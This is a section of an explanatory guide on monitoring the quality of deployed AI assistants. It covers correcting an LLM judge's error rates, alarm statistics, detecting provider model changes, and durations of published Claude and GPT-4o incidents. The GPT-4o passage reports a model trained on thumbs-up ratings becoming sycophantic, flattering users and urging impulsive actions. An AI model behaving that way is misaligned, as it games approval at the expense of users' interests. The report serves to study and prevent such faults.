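The problem also affects successive versions of the same product. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared 20 pairs of coding-agent versions on 250 software issues, using the projects' own tests to determine which fixes worked. Three judges with unchanged models and prompts assessed the same fixes. Reusing the old version's calibration increased the average error in the comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5. In eight of 60 comparisons, the uncorrected judge's interval indicated an improvement that the test results couldn't establish.

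Li also found that judges accepted more of the failed fixes from more capable agents, and saw the same pattern in a follow-up on eight configurations of another coding system. The evidence is observational, but it makes sense that a better agent's remaining mistakes are harder to spot. If an upgrade reduced the retailer's *r* from 0.90 to 0.70 and left the true failure rate at 3%, the old calibration would give 2.3%, and the rate would appear to have fallen by almost a quarter.

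Having the judge relabel old examples every day won't reveal that its error rates differ on a new version's responses, because neither the judge nor the examples have changed. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) similarly notes that a new version's style can change the judge's errors even when customers' requests stay identical. It recommends labelling some of the new version's responses and testing whether the calibrated scores are right on average. If they aren't, the operator should recalibrate or not report a rate for that version. The test needs many labels to detect small changes. For example, reliably distinguishing a false-positive rate of 3% from one of 2% takes about 3,800 acceptable responses from each version.

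Li recommends having people label both versions' results on the same tasks and using the judge only to supplement those labels. The judge may add little. With 80 labelled tasks, it narrowed the interval by only 5%, about as much as labelling nine more tasks would have. Two versions of an agent usually succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks, which leaves few differences for the judge to detect.

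### When an uncorrected trend is enough

If the judge's error rates are stable, the change in the measured rate is *r* − *f* times the true change, so a true rise of one point appears as a rise of 0.88 points. The retailer can use an uncorrected chart to see whether failures are rising, as long as it doesn't read the charted rate as the true rate.

Relative changes are more misleading. If the true rate doubles from 3% to 6%, the measured rate rises by 57%, from 4.64% to 7.28%. If the true rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the measured rate rises by only 4%, from 2.09% to 2.18%. A team that investigates only increases of 10% or more would miss the doubling of the rare failure.

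Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate. It applies the correction when *f* reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the judge's bias approaches the smallest change the company wants to detect. By that rule, the retailer should correct both of its rates, because an *f* of 2% is 43% of the measured 4.64% and nearly all of the measured 2.09%.

Correcting every week with the same *r* and *f* changes the scale of the chart but not its shape. Estimating them again each week can make the chart noisier. If people check 350 acceptable responses a week, sampling error in *f* alone would move the corrected rate by up to about 1.6 percentage points either way in most weeks. It is better to pool several months of human labels and to start a new pool when the judge or the assistant changes.

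An operator with a fixed limit on failures can convert that limit instead of the measured rate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does this for a statistical test of whether a model's failure rate is acceptable. If the retailer allows 2% of responses to fail, the corresponding limit on the rate its judge measures is 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.02, or 3.76%. The accuracy of that limit depends on the estimates of *r* and *f*. If *f* is really 3%, a true failure rate of 2% would produce a measured rate of 4.74%, and the retailer would wrongly conclude that its assistant had exceeded the limit.

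## Deciding when a change deserves an alarm

Code can check the format of all 200,000 daily responses within seconds, so an alarm can alert an engineer to a surge in formatting failures within the hour. Factual errors, toxic output and most false refusals are found only by labelling samples, and a day's sample is usually too small to distinguish a real change from chance. The retailer therefore needs fast alarms for the checks that run on every response and slow alarms for the sampled labels.

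### Error budgets and burn rates

Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter from its handbook on running reliable services, starts from a service-level objective (SLO), a target for the share of good events over a period. If the retailer wants 99.5% of responses to have a valid format over 30 days, its error budget is the remaining 0.5%, or 30,000 of 6 million responses. The burn rate is the current failure rate divided by the allowed failure rate. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts 30 days. At a burn rate of 14.4, 7.2% of responses fail, so one hour produces about 600 failures and uses 2% of the budget.

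An alarm that fires whenever more than 0.5% of responses fail over ten minutes would be too sensitive. Google calculates that such a rule could fire 144 times a day while the service still met its target. Waiting until the rate has stayed high for an hour is no better, because a total outage would trigger the alarm no sooner than a slight problem, and one good minute would restart the hour-long wait. Google recommends checking the failure rate over a long and a short window together. The table applies its suggested settings to the retailer.

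| Burn rate | Failure rate | Long window | Short window | Budget used | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 | 7.2% | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 2% | Page an engineer |
| 6 | 3.0% | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 5% | Page an engineer |
| 3 | 1.5% | 24 hours | 2 hours | 10% | Open a ticket |
| 1 | 0.5% | 3 days | 6 hours | 10% | Open a ticket |

The alarm fires only if the failure rate exceeds the limit in both windows. The long window filters out brief problems, and the short one ends the alarm within minutes of a repair. If every response suddenly failed, the one-hour average would pass 7.2% after about four minutes. If 20% failed, it would take about 22 minutes.

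These settings don't suit every service. A service with ten requests an hour and a 99.9% target is allowed only about seven failures a month, so a single failure uses 14% of its budget. The retailer would have this problem if it gave each low-traffic language its own budget. Google suggests combining related services or adding artificial requests, but warns that successful artificial requests can hide failures that affect real users. The retailer should therefore count real and artificial requests separately. If the target is as loose as 90%, even a total outage has a burn rate of only 10, so the 14.4 alarm can never fire.

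An error budget also doesn't detect changes that stay within it. If formatting failures normally affect 0.1% of responses and the rate triples to 0.3%, none of the four alarms in the table will fire. To detect the increase, the retailer would have to compare the rate with earlier rates, as it does for sampled labels.

### The smallest change a sample can show

Suppose people label 2,000 random responses a day and find that 1% fail. The sampling error for one day is large, so the retailer compares whole weeks, which also have the same number of weekdays and weekend days. With 14,000 labels a week, each weekly rate has a standard error of 0.084 percentage points. The difference between two weeks has a standard error √2 times as large, or 0.119 points.

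If nothing has changed, chance alone produces a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors, or 0.23 points, in 5% of comparisons. The retailer could set its alarm there. But a true rise of exactly 0.23 points would trigger the alarm only about half the time, because the measured difference is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. To trigger the alarm 80% of the time, the true rise must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The minimum detectable change is therefore

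(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

where *p* is the usual failure rate and *n* is the number of labels in each week. For the retailer this is 0.33 points, so it can reliably detect only a rise to about 1.33%. The formula is slightly optimistic, because a higher failure rate also has a larger sampling error. Allowing for that raises the figure to 0.36 points.

At 2,000 labels a day, the retailer would probably miss a rise in the rate of bad responses from 1% to 1.2%, which would mean 400 more bad responses a day. Reliably detecting a rise to 1.1% would take about 22,000 labels a day. With the current 2,000, a failure that affects 0.1% of responses would have to more than double before the retailer could reliably detect the increase.

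These figures assume correct labels. If the 2,000 daily labels come from a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable responses, the minimum detectable change grows from 0.33 to 0.64 points. But judge labels are cheap. Collecting 20,000 a day costs about $200 and lowers the minimum detectable change to 0.20 points, provided the judge's error rates stay the same.

Pinterest uses the same formula for its weekly alarms. Dobi and colleagues report minimum detectable changes of 5.0% to 6.5% of the usual rate in three policy areas, with 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day. The retailer's minimum detectable change of 0.33 points is a third of its usual rate. Pinterest pages someone when a weekly shift exceeds the minimum detectable change, which is a stricter threshold than 1.96 standard errors. The formula implies that this stricter threshold cuts false alarms from 5% of comparisons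 to about 0.5%, but that a true change of exactly the threshold size triggers the alarm only half the time.

Dobi and colleagues treat the formula as a best case because it assumes that daily errors are independent. If the correlation between neighbouring days is 0.3 and fades quickly over longer gaps, the variance of a weekly average grows by a factor of about 1.7, and the retailer's minimum detectable change rises to about 0.43 points. Pinterest checks its figures against past fluctuations. In many of its policy areas, topic shifts and inconsistent labelling cause more daily variation than sampling error does, and adding labels does not reduce either of these.

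### Faults that disappear in the average

A severe fault can be hard to detect in the overall failure rate if it affects few requests. Suppose the retailer's usual failure rate is 2%, and a fault raises it to 50% for 0.8% of requests. The overall rate rises by 0.008 × 48, or 0.38 points. With 2,000 labels a day, the minimum detectable change at a 2% failure rate is 0.47 points. After a full week, the comparison would trigger an alarm only about six times in ten. By then, the fault would have caused more than 5,000 extra failures. The 0.8% figure is realistic. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that a routing bug initially affected that share of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in August 2025.

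Splitting the labels by server pool exposes the fault. If one pool handles the affected 0.8% of requests, about 16 of the day's 2,000 labels come from it. On average, fewer than one of those 16 is normally a failure, but the fault raises that to about eight. An alarm that requires at least four failures would detect the fault on its first day 99% of the time. A healthy pool would trigger the alarm by chance about once in 4,000 days.

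Splitting also helped in *Who Drifted*, which simulated monitoring with stored evaluation scores. When quality fell in only one topic, a test that pooled all topics never detected the drop, even with the strong judge scoring 30% of the items. Separate tests for each topic detected it at the same sampling rates, though not in every run. The retailer still has to choose the right split, because a chart divided by language dilutes a fault in one server pool just as much as an undivided chart does.

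### Counting false alarms

Each extra split of the data adds another chance of a false alarm. If the retailer tracks four kinds of failure in ten customer groups and tests each combination daily at the 5% level, it runs 40 tests a day and should expect two false alarms a day even if nothing changes. If the tests are independent, at least one alarm will fire on 87% of days. Engineers will soon stop checking the alarms.

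The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which limits the chance of any false alarm on a given day to 5%. Each test must then reach 3.23 standard errors instead of 1.96, which raises the minimum detectable change in the weekly comparison from 0.33 points to 0.48. With 125 pools of equal size, a pool alarm that misfires once in 4,000 days per pool would still produce about one false alarm a month. The retailer can reserve alarms for the splits most likely to isolate a fault and leave the rest on a dashboard for investigations.

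Repeating one test also creates false alarms, because a 5% significance level limits the false-alarm rate to 5% only if the operator runs the test once, at a time chosen in advance. *Who Drifted* tried what it calls the industry default, a test at the 5% level on a rolling window, repeated whenever a new score arrives. This method raised a false alarm in 75% of the simulated streams where nothing changed. In 16 of the 60 streams that did change, the alarm came before the change.

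### Control charts and cumulative sums

In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) argues that monitoring a deployed model is a problem of statistical process control, the methods factories use to detect when a machine has gone out of adjustment. An operator picks a score to track, learns how it normally varies, and sets a rule for raising an alarm that balances false alarms against delay in detecting real changes.

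A control chart is the simplest such rule. The retailer draws a line at the usual daily count of 20 failures in 2,000 labels and a limit three standard deviations above it, at about 33. If the failure rate stays the same, the count exceeds the limit by chance about once a year. The chart is good at catching sudden large changes. But if the failure rate rises from 1% to 1.33%, the count exceeds the limit on only about 9% of days, and the alarm takes 11 days on average.

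A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, detects small lasting changes sooner because it carries evidence from one day to the next. The statistician E. S. Page published the idea in 1954. Each day the retailer updates

*S* = max(0, previous *S* + failures today − 23),

where 23 is roughly midway between the usual 20 failures and the 26 or 27 it wants to detect. On ordinary days the sum returns to zero. Suppose the alarm fires when *S* passes 18. Daily counts of 21, 27, 25, 30, 28 and 29 give sums of 0, 4, 6, 13, 18 and 24, so the alarm fires on the sixth day, although no single day came near the chart's limit. This rule takes about six days on average to detect a rise to 1.33%, and it gives fewer false alarms than the chart.

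A CUSUM is sensitive to errors in the baseline. One week of labels gives a rate of 1% with a margin of error of about 0.16 percentage points, so the true average could be 23 failures a day instead of 20. The sum would then no longer tend to return to zero, and false alarms would come roughly once a month. The retailer should estimate the baseline from several quiet weeks and re-estimate it after every deliberate change to the assistant.

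### Tests that allow constant checking

An anytime-valid test limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the test, however often the operator looks. One way to build such a test is to imagine betting against the claim that nothing has changed. The retailer starts with a stake of 1 and, after each labelled response, multiplies the stake by

1 + λ(*x* − 0.01),

where *x* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet, chosen before seeing the label. With λ at one third, a failure multiplies the stake by 1.33 and an acceptable response by 0.997. If the true failure rate is 1% or less, the stake does not grow on average. By a result called Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20. The retailer can check after every label and raise the alarm when the stake reaches 20.

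A day with 20 failures in 2,000 labels multiplies the stake by 0.4, and a day with 30 multiplies it by about seven. If the rate rises to 1.33% on the first day of the test, the stake typically passes 20 in about three days. After a quiet month, though, the stake is close to zero, and a fault that begins then takes far longer to detect. To reduce that delay, the software can bet less while the evidence is weak, or the retailer can restart the test regularly, though each restart adds another 5% chance of a false alarm.

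*Who Drifted* used a betting test to detect changes in a judge model and compared it with Page–Hinkley, a relative of the CUSUM. Both kept false alarms below 10%. When a new version of the judge was slightly more lenient, the betting test detected the change in 97% of runs on one dataset and 83% on another, while Page–Hinkley detected it in 8% and 40%. Page–Hinkley also needed a separate set of unchanged streams to set its threshold.

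The guarantee can mean a long delay before an alarm, as *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* shows. The method adds judge labels to a few trusted ones, computes a lower bound on the average failure rate since monitoring began, and raises an alarm when that bound exceeds the original rate plus a tolerance. In one test, a small model answered benchmark questions, and the monitor received one trusted label and 15 unlabelled answers at each step. Harder questions began at step 200, and the true average passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with about step 530 when the monitor used the trusted labels alone.

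At 50 human labels a day, the 220 steps between the breach and the alarm would take the retailer more than four days. The questions in this test were chosen because a stronger model had failed on them, and a milder change would take longer to detect. Part of the delay comes from averaging over all results since the start. If the retailer's assistant fails 1% of the time for 100 days and then 2% of the time for ten, the average rises only to 1.09%. Restarting the monitor with each release would keep results from earlier versions out of the average.

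By default, the method limits the chance of a false alarm to 25% over the entire run, which is stricter than it sounds. With independent daily tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm exceeds 25% within six days.

The judge saved only about 30 steps in this test. A better judge saves more steps. The average alarm came at step 450 with GPT-4.1 and step 509 with a model of three billion parameters. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) cites a result that correcting a judge's predictions with trusted labels saves at most half of the labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. The paper also treats an update as a three-way decision about whether accuracy has improved, worsened or stayed within a stated tolerance. An operator who waits only for an alarm can't tell whether accuracy is unchanged or there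 are too few labels to detect a change.

### A worse product, different users or a different judge

A real rise in the measured failure rate can have at least three causes, and rolling back the assistant fixes only one of them. The table shows which checks tell the causes apart when only one is present.

| Check | Worse product | Different user mix | Stricter judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured failure rate | Rises | Rises | Rises |
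| Rate reweighted to the old mix | Rises | Stays the same | Rises |
| Judge's labels on stored responses | Stay the same | Stay the same | Change |
| Fixed test prompts, checked by code or people | More failures | No change | No change |

Suppose a retailer's assistant fails on 3% of questions about returns, which make up 20% of traffic, and on 0.5% of all other questions. The overall failure rate is 1.0%. After Christmas, returns grow to half of all questions, and the overall rate rises to 1.75% although the assistant is no worse at either kind. To test whether the change in traffic explains the rise, the retailer calculates the current failure rate for each topic and averages the rates using the old shares of traffic. Here that gives 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 0.5%, or 1.0% again.

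The alarm was still useful, because 3,500 customers a day now get a bad answer instead of 2,000. The remedy is to improve the answers about returns. Reweighting also doesn't correct for changes within a topic. If customers start asking harder questions about returns, perhaps about gifts bought abroad, the failure rate for that topic rises and the product appears to have got worse. Someone has to read the new failures to tell whether the product or the questions changed.

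Having the judge relabel old examples shows whether the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* runs this test on a fixed set of human-labelled responses, called anchors, alongside a test of the product. If the anchor alarm comes first, or within a set number of items after the product alarm, the software attributes the change to the judge. Otherwise, it attributes the change to the product.

The waiting period matters because a stricter judge also lowers the product's scores, and the product alarm may fire first. In 120 simulated runs on one dataset, a real judge model received stricter instructions partway through. The software wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 29 runs with a wait of 50 items, and in 10 runs with a wait of 300. On a second dataset, where the instructions shifted the scores more, the longer wait eliminated these errors.

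There must also be many anchors, and the judge must score them often. Another test artificially shifted the judge's scores. With 200 anchors and one anchor re-scored for every five items, the software reached no wrong verdicts in 60 runs. With 50 anchors and one re-scored for every 20 items, it wrongly attributed the shift to the product in 48 of the 60 runs. For the retailer, re-scoring at the faster rate would add 400 judge calls to the daily 2,000, at a cost of about $4 a day.

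Even when the software attributes an alarm to a change in the judge, the product may have changed too. When both changed at once, the software attributed the alarm to the judge by design, because a changed judge makes the product alarm untrustworthy. After such a result, the retailer should have people label a sample of recent responses before it dismisses the alarm.

Pinterest also checks its judge when a measured rate rises, because false flags inflate the rates of rare violations. Dobi and colleagues report that when an alarm fires, the team relabels the same sample and sends the cases that most influence the estimate to specialists. If the labels turn out to be biased, the team remeasures the judge's error rates and corrects the estimates for the affected days.

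### Asking the same questions every day

With fixed test prompts, changes in the user mix can't affect the comparison. The retailer could send 200 questions with known answers through the whole assistant each day, using invented customers whose orders never change. If an answer about the return window changes but the policy and help pages have not, the cause is the model, the prompt, the software or chance. Repeating the question several times helps to rule out chance. The retailer has to update the expected answers when its policy changes and exclude the test traffic from its failure rates.

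A one-letter prompt can cheaply show whether a rented model has changed. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour and recorded the log probability the model assigned to each possible first token. These values vary slightly between identical requests, so they compared averages over consecutive groups of 24 requests. They flagged a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks costs about $0.14, compared with $332 for an alternative based on exam questions.

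Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities, but the method that Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* needs only the model's output. They look for prompts on which two candidates for the first token are almost equally likely. To find them, they send random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that give different outputs. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most production services.

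Near-ties between tokens are sensitive to model changes because a low temperature magnifies small differences in score. If two tokens are tied, each appears half the time. If a model update raises one token's score by 0.2, its share grows to 55% at a temperature of 1 but to 88% at 0.1. The method was as accurate as tracking log probabilities and cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only the model's output.

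Neither technique can show whether the answers got better or worse, or whether the provider changed the model or only the machines it runs on. A detected change is a reason to rerun the 200 questions and label more of that day's traffic.

Fixed prompts can also miss a fault that affects few requests. If 0.8% of requests go to faulty servers, fewer than two of 200 daily prompts will reach those servers on average, and on one day in five none will. The retailer should therefore send the prompts separately through each region or server address it can select.

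## Detecting and responding to incidents: how long it takes and why

By the time an alarm fires, customers may have been getting bad answers for days. Suppose the retailer's search team rebuilds the index on a Monday at 10:00, and the new index contains last year's returns policy. The fault starts with the first wrong answer. Detection comes on Thursday at 10:00, when the cumulative sum of daily failures passes its limit and the retailer learns of the fault. Mitigation comes at 11:00, when an engineer restores the previous index and customers stop getting the wrong answer. Resolution comes the following Tuesday, when the team repairs the software that picked up last year's policy.

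Detection takes 72 hours and response takes another hour. If the fault raises the failure rate from 1% to 1.5%, it causes about 1,000 extra failures a day, or roughly 3,000 before detection and 40 after it. Halving the time to detection would prevent about 1,500 failures, compared with about 20 from halving the response time.

Companies measure response time from different starting points. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, measure time to mitigation from the start of the fault, which would give 73 hours for this incident. A company that measures from detection would report one hour. The common abbreviation MTTR is also ambiguous, because the R can stand for recovery, repair or resolution. In GitLab's *Incident Metrics*, it means time to mitigation, with a target of under 30 minutes.

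### Why the average misleads

MTTR is a mean, and a few very long incidents can dominate a mean. Benninghoff (2025), in *Measuring Incident Duration*, modelled one company's incidents with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve. Half of the incidents end within 70 minutes and 95% within about nine hours. The mean of such a distribution is

exp(μ + σ²/2),

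where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm. With Benninghoff's values of 4.25 and 1.25, it is 153 minutes, more than twice the median. For a company with ten incidents a year, the standard error of the yearly mean is about 60% of the mean itself. The figure can therefore halve or double from one year to the next without any change in how the company works.

Benninghoff also simulated how often a company could tell that its incidents had become 10% shorter. With 100 incidents before the improvement and 100 after it, a statistical test detected the difference only 9% of the time, even using the geometric mean, which is less sensitive to extreme values. Detecting it 96% of the time took 4,000 incidents before and 4,000 after, which would take 80 years to collect at 100 incidents a year.

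Google's Davidovič, in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, also concludes that mean times to recovery and mitigation are poorly suited to decisions or trend analysis. Datadog engineers de Vesine and Luck warn that such averages also create perverse incentives. Benninghoff thinks it would be a mistake to stop measuring durations altogether, because large improvements do show up. A 50% reduction was detectable 97% of the time with 100 incidents on each side of the comparison, though few retailers will have that many.

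The average leaves out faults that nobody notices. If the retailer has nine incidents of one hour and one of 30 days, the average is about 73 hours. If nobody notices the 30-day fault, the average is one hour. Better monitoring can therefore make the average worse, and a team that wants a good average has a reason not to look for slow faults.

It is more useful to list each incident with its dates and the number of responses affected, and to track how many the company found before its customers did. GitLab's target is to detect more than 80% of its serious incidents internally. The retailer can also test its monitoring by adding ten known bad answers a day to the 2,000 awaiting labels. The daily count should rise from about 20 to nearly 30, depending on how many the judge catches, and the alarm should fire within three or four days. If the alarm doesn't fire, a real fault of that size would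 probably go unnoticed too.

### Seven faults with published dates

Three published incidents, involving seven faults, show how long quality problems can last. The dates in the table come from Anthropic's postmortem on Claude, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

| Fault | Start | Fixed or reverted | Days | What hid it |
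|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 | Few requests affected at first, noisy evaluations |
| Claude: stray characters | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 | Overlap with two other faults |
| Claude: most probable token dropped | August 25, 2025 | September 4 (Haiku 3.5), September 12 (Opus 3) | 10, 18 | Bug appeared only under certain conditions |
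| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 | Internal tests showed only a slight loss |
| Claude Code: earlier reasoning deleted | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 | Staff used different builds |
| Claude Code: length limit in the prompt | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 | Narrow evaluations |
| GPT-4o: flattery | April 24, 2025 | About April 29 | 5 | Ratings that rewarded flattery |

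The median duration is 10 days if we count the dropped-token fault as ending with the repair of Haiku 3.5, and 15 days if we count it as ending with the repair of Opus 3. These are also faults that two companies noticed and chose to describe publicly, so the typical quality fault could be longer or shorter.

Only OpenAI's account gives the day the company recognised the problem. Anthropic's two accounts give start and repair dates but no exact detection date for any of the six Claude faults. Readers can't split the time from start to repair into detection and response, although the accounts suggest that detection and diagnosis took most of it.

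### Claude, August to September 2025

On August 5, some short requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for conversations of up to a million tokens. The error affected 0.8% of the model's requests, too few to stand out in an overall average. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of the model's requests.

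Some users had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing, because once a request reached the wrong server, follow-up questions would probably go there too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one misrouted message. On Amazon's Bedrock service, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, so a retailer using the model through Bedrock would have found few misrouted requests in its own traffic.

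Users complained from early August, but Anthropic found the reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. The time to detection was a few days if measured to the first complaints, and about three weeks if measured to the start of the investigation. The retailer should record both dates, and the date it confirms the fault.

By late August, two more faults had begun. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or code an obvious syntax error. The other was a bug in the software that finds the most probable next tokens, a calculation spread across several chips.

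That bug's history began with a mismatch between steps of the calculation that used 16-bit numbers and steps that used 32-bit numbers. The steps could give different results for which token was most probable, and the software sometimes dropped the most probable token. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a separate bug in a fast, approximate search for the top tokens. With some combinations of model setup and batch size, that search could return entirely wrong tokens. One request might succeed while an identical one failed, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome.

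When complaints jumped on August 29, Anthropic's staff didn't immediately connect them to that day's load-balancing change. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. The company's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading many of the conversations they needed to reproduce the faults.

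Fixing one model didn't always lead quickly to fixes for the others. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison, 2025) quotes a notice that Opus 4.1 was degraded for 56.5 hours before a rollback on August 28. The dates match the stray-character fault, which continued on Sonnet 4 for another five days. On September 9, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) announced that two issues had been resolved. Three days later, it added that one had also affected Opus 3.

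### Claude Code, March to April 2026

The Claude Code faults came from changes to the product around the model. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long periods of thinking made the screen appear frozen. In the company's tests, this made the model slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default, and the company restored the high setting after 34 days. No software had malfunctioned, so a search for bugs would not have found the cause.

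The March 26 change did contain a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete old reasoning once, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, it deleted reasoning on every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had made earlier choices. The deletions also prevented the software from reusing stored computation, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. At the retailer, a jump in the cost per conversation could be a similar early sign.

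The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Staff often used a version built for testing new features, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One, a change in how the product displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

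On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, staff removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. They reverted the change on April 20.

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, before two of the three faults existed. When complaints are already high, a new fault is easy to mistake for the old one. The retailer can reduce this risk by pausing unrelated releases during an investigation, or at least by comparing complaints before and after each release.

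Some users had enough data to study the decline themselves. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had moved towards editing code before researching it. The symptoms fit the causes Anthropic described, though its account doesn't confirm every claim in the audit. A retailer that keeps its own traces could look for similar changes in its assistant's tool calls without waiting for the provider to announce a fault.

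### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, over Thursday and Friday, April 24–25, 2025. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, the company had recognised that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

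Before launch, the update had done well in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave two versions to different groups of users and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns. However, OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward signal when training the update. A model trained to give pleasing answers can score well on ratings because it flatters people. OpenAI believes the new signal helped weaken the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, though it suspects that several changes contributed.

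Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and chose to trust the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions. It later said this was "the wrong call" and committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when A/B results look good.

The company probably recognised this fault sooner than the others because the update reached all its intended users within two days and staff were watching the release closely. Engineers have much less evidence to work with when a fault affects 0.8% of requests and begins with no announced change.

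### Evidence from larger incident records

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, compared Microsoft's generative AI incidents with those in its other cloud services, using records from June 2020 to February 2024.

| Measure | Generative AI services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by people, not automated monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
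| False alarms among monitor reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to mitigation, in undisclosed units | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Different monitors per 100 monitor-reported incidents | 25.9 | 74.4 |

Generative AI incidents took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate, and longer for every type of repair. Immature monitoring probably explains part of this, since nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. Chen and colleagues also point out that one symptom can have many causes. Gibberish, for example, may come from a faulty chip, a wrong setting or a code error. Among the serious incidents they studied closely, 10.7% involved poor responses and 3.8% a malfunctioning content filter. Users often had to report such invalid output.

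Ranganathan and colleagues, also at Microsoft, studied 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025. Automated monitoring caught 74% of them before customers reported a problem. A quarter of incidents still took more than about 32 hours to mitigate in April, and more than about 49 hours in May. Urgent fixes that deployed new code or settings took longest because engineers had to validate them.

All 156 incidents came with an HTTP error code, which ordinary monitoring looks for. Ranganathan and colleagues attribute only about five of them to settings that produced invalid output. Their 74% detection rate therefore applies to visible failures, and the rate for fluent wrong answers is probably much lower.

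Outages are usually much shorter than the quality faults in the three published cases. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of AI service disruptions from January 2025 to October 2026, includes 303 Anthropic incidents relevant to developers that lasted between one hour and a day. They total 838 hours, an average of 2.8 hours each, while OpenAI's 175 incidents average 5.1 hours. These averages leave out anything longer than a day. A ChatGPT outage on February 10, 2026, caused by a shortage of computing capacity, was also short, and OpenAI (2026) stabilised the service after about 105 minutes. Users who get an error message know at once that something has failed.

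### From the alarm to the repair

The retailer starts by checking the sample that triggered the alarm. In the outdated-policy example, three days of labels contain 90 failures in 6,000 responses, where the retailer would expect 60. People should reread those 90 and some of the responses that the judge passed. If they agree with nearly all the labels, the rise in failures isn't due to the judge becoming stricter. A new sample at this stage would mix changes in the labels with chance differences between samples.

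The team then looks for the affected part of the traffic. Returns questions make up a fifth of the retailer's traffic and usually fail 3% of the time, while the rest fail 0.5% of the time. At those rates, the 6,000 labels would contain 36 failures about returns and 24 about other topics. This time there are 66 about returns, and the number about other topics is unchanged. The traces show that most of the extra failures used the new index and retrieved the same old page. The team should also check other products that use this index, because a fault can remain in one product after it is fixed in another. Anthropic's dropped-token bug, for example, remained on Opus 3 for eight days after the company had rolled it back on Haiku 3.5.

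Engineers can stop a fault before they fully understand it. They can roll back the release that started the failures or, if they can't identify it, switch off the affected function and send returns questions to human staff. OpenAI quickly changed the prompt to reduce the harm while it prepared a slower rollback. At Microsoft, Chen and colleagues found that code errors caused 21.5% of serious generative AI incidents, but only 7.6% of repairs changed the code, while 15.2% were rollbacks. Incidents with a written troubleshooting guide also ended sooner, so each alarm should link to one, though easier incidents may be more likely to have a guide.

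For a dangerous fault, such as revealing customers' addresses, the retailer should switch off the function first and confirm the labels afterwards. An unnecessary rollback takes an hour of work if the team has rehearsed the procedure. For a small rise in rude replies, it is usually worth checking for a few hours before acting.

The team also has to check that the repair worked. It would need about 1,000 new labelled answers from ordinary traffic to show that the failure rate for returns questions has fallen from 5.5% to 3%. It could find out within minutes whether the old policy still appears by asking about opened headphones 20 times. The team should do both, because the old page might not have been the only cause.

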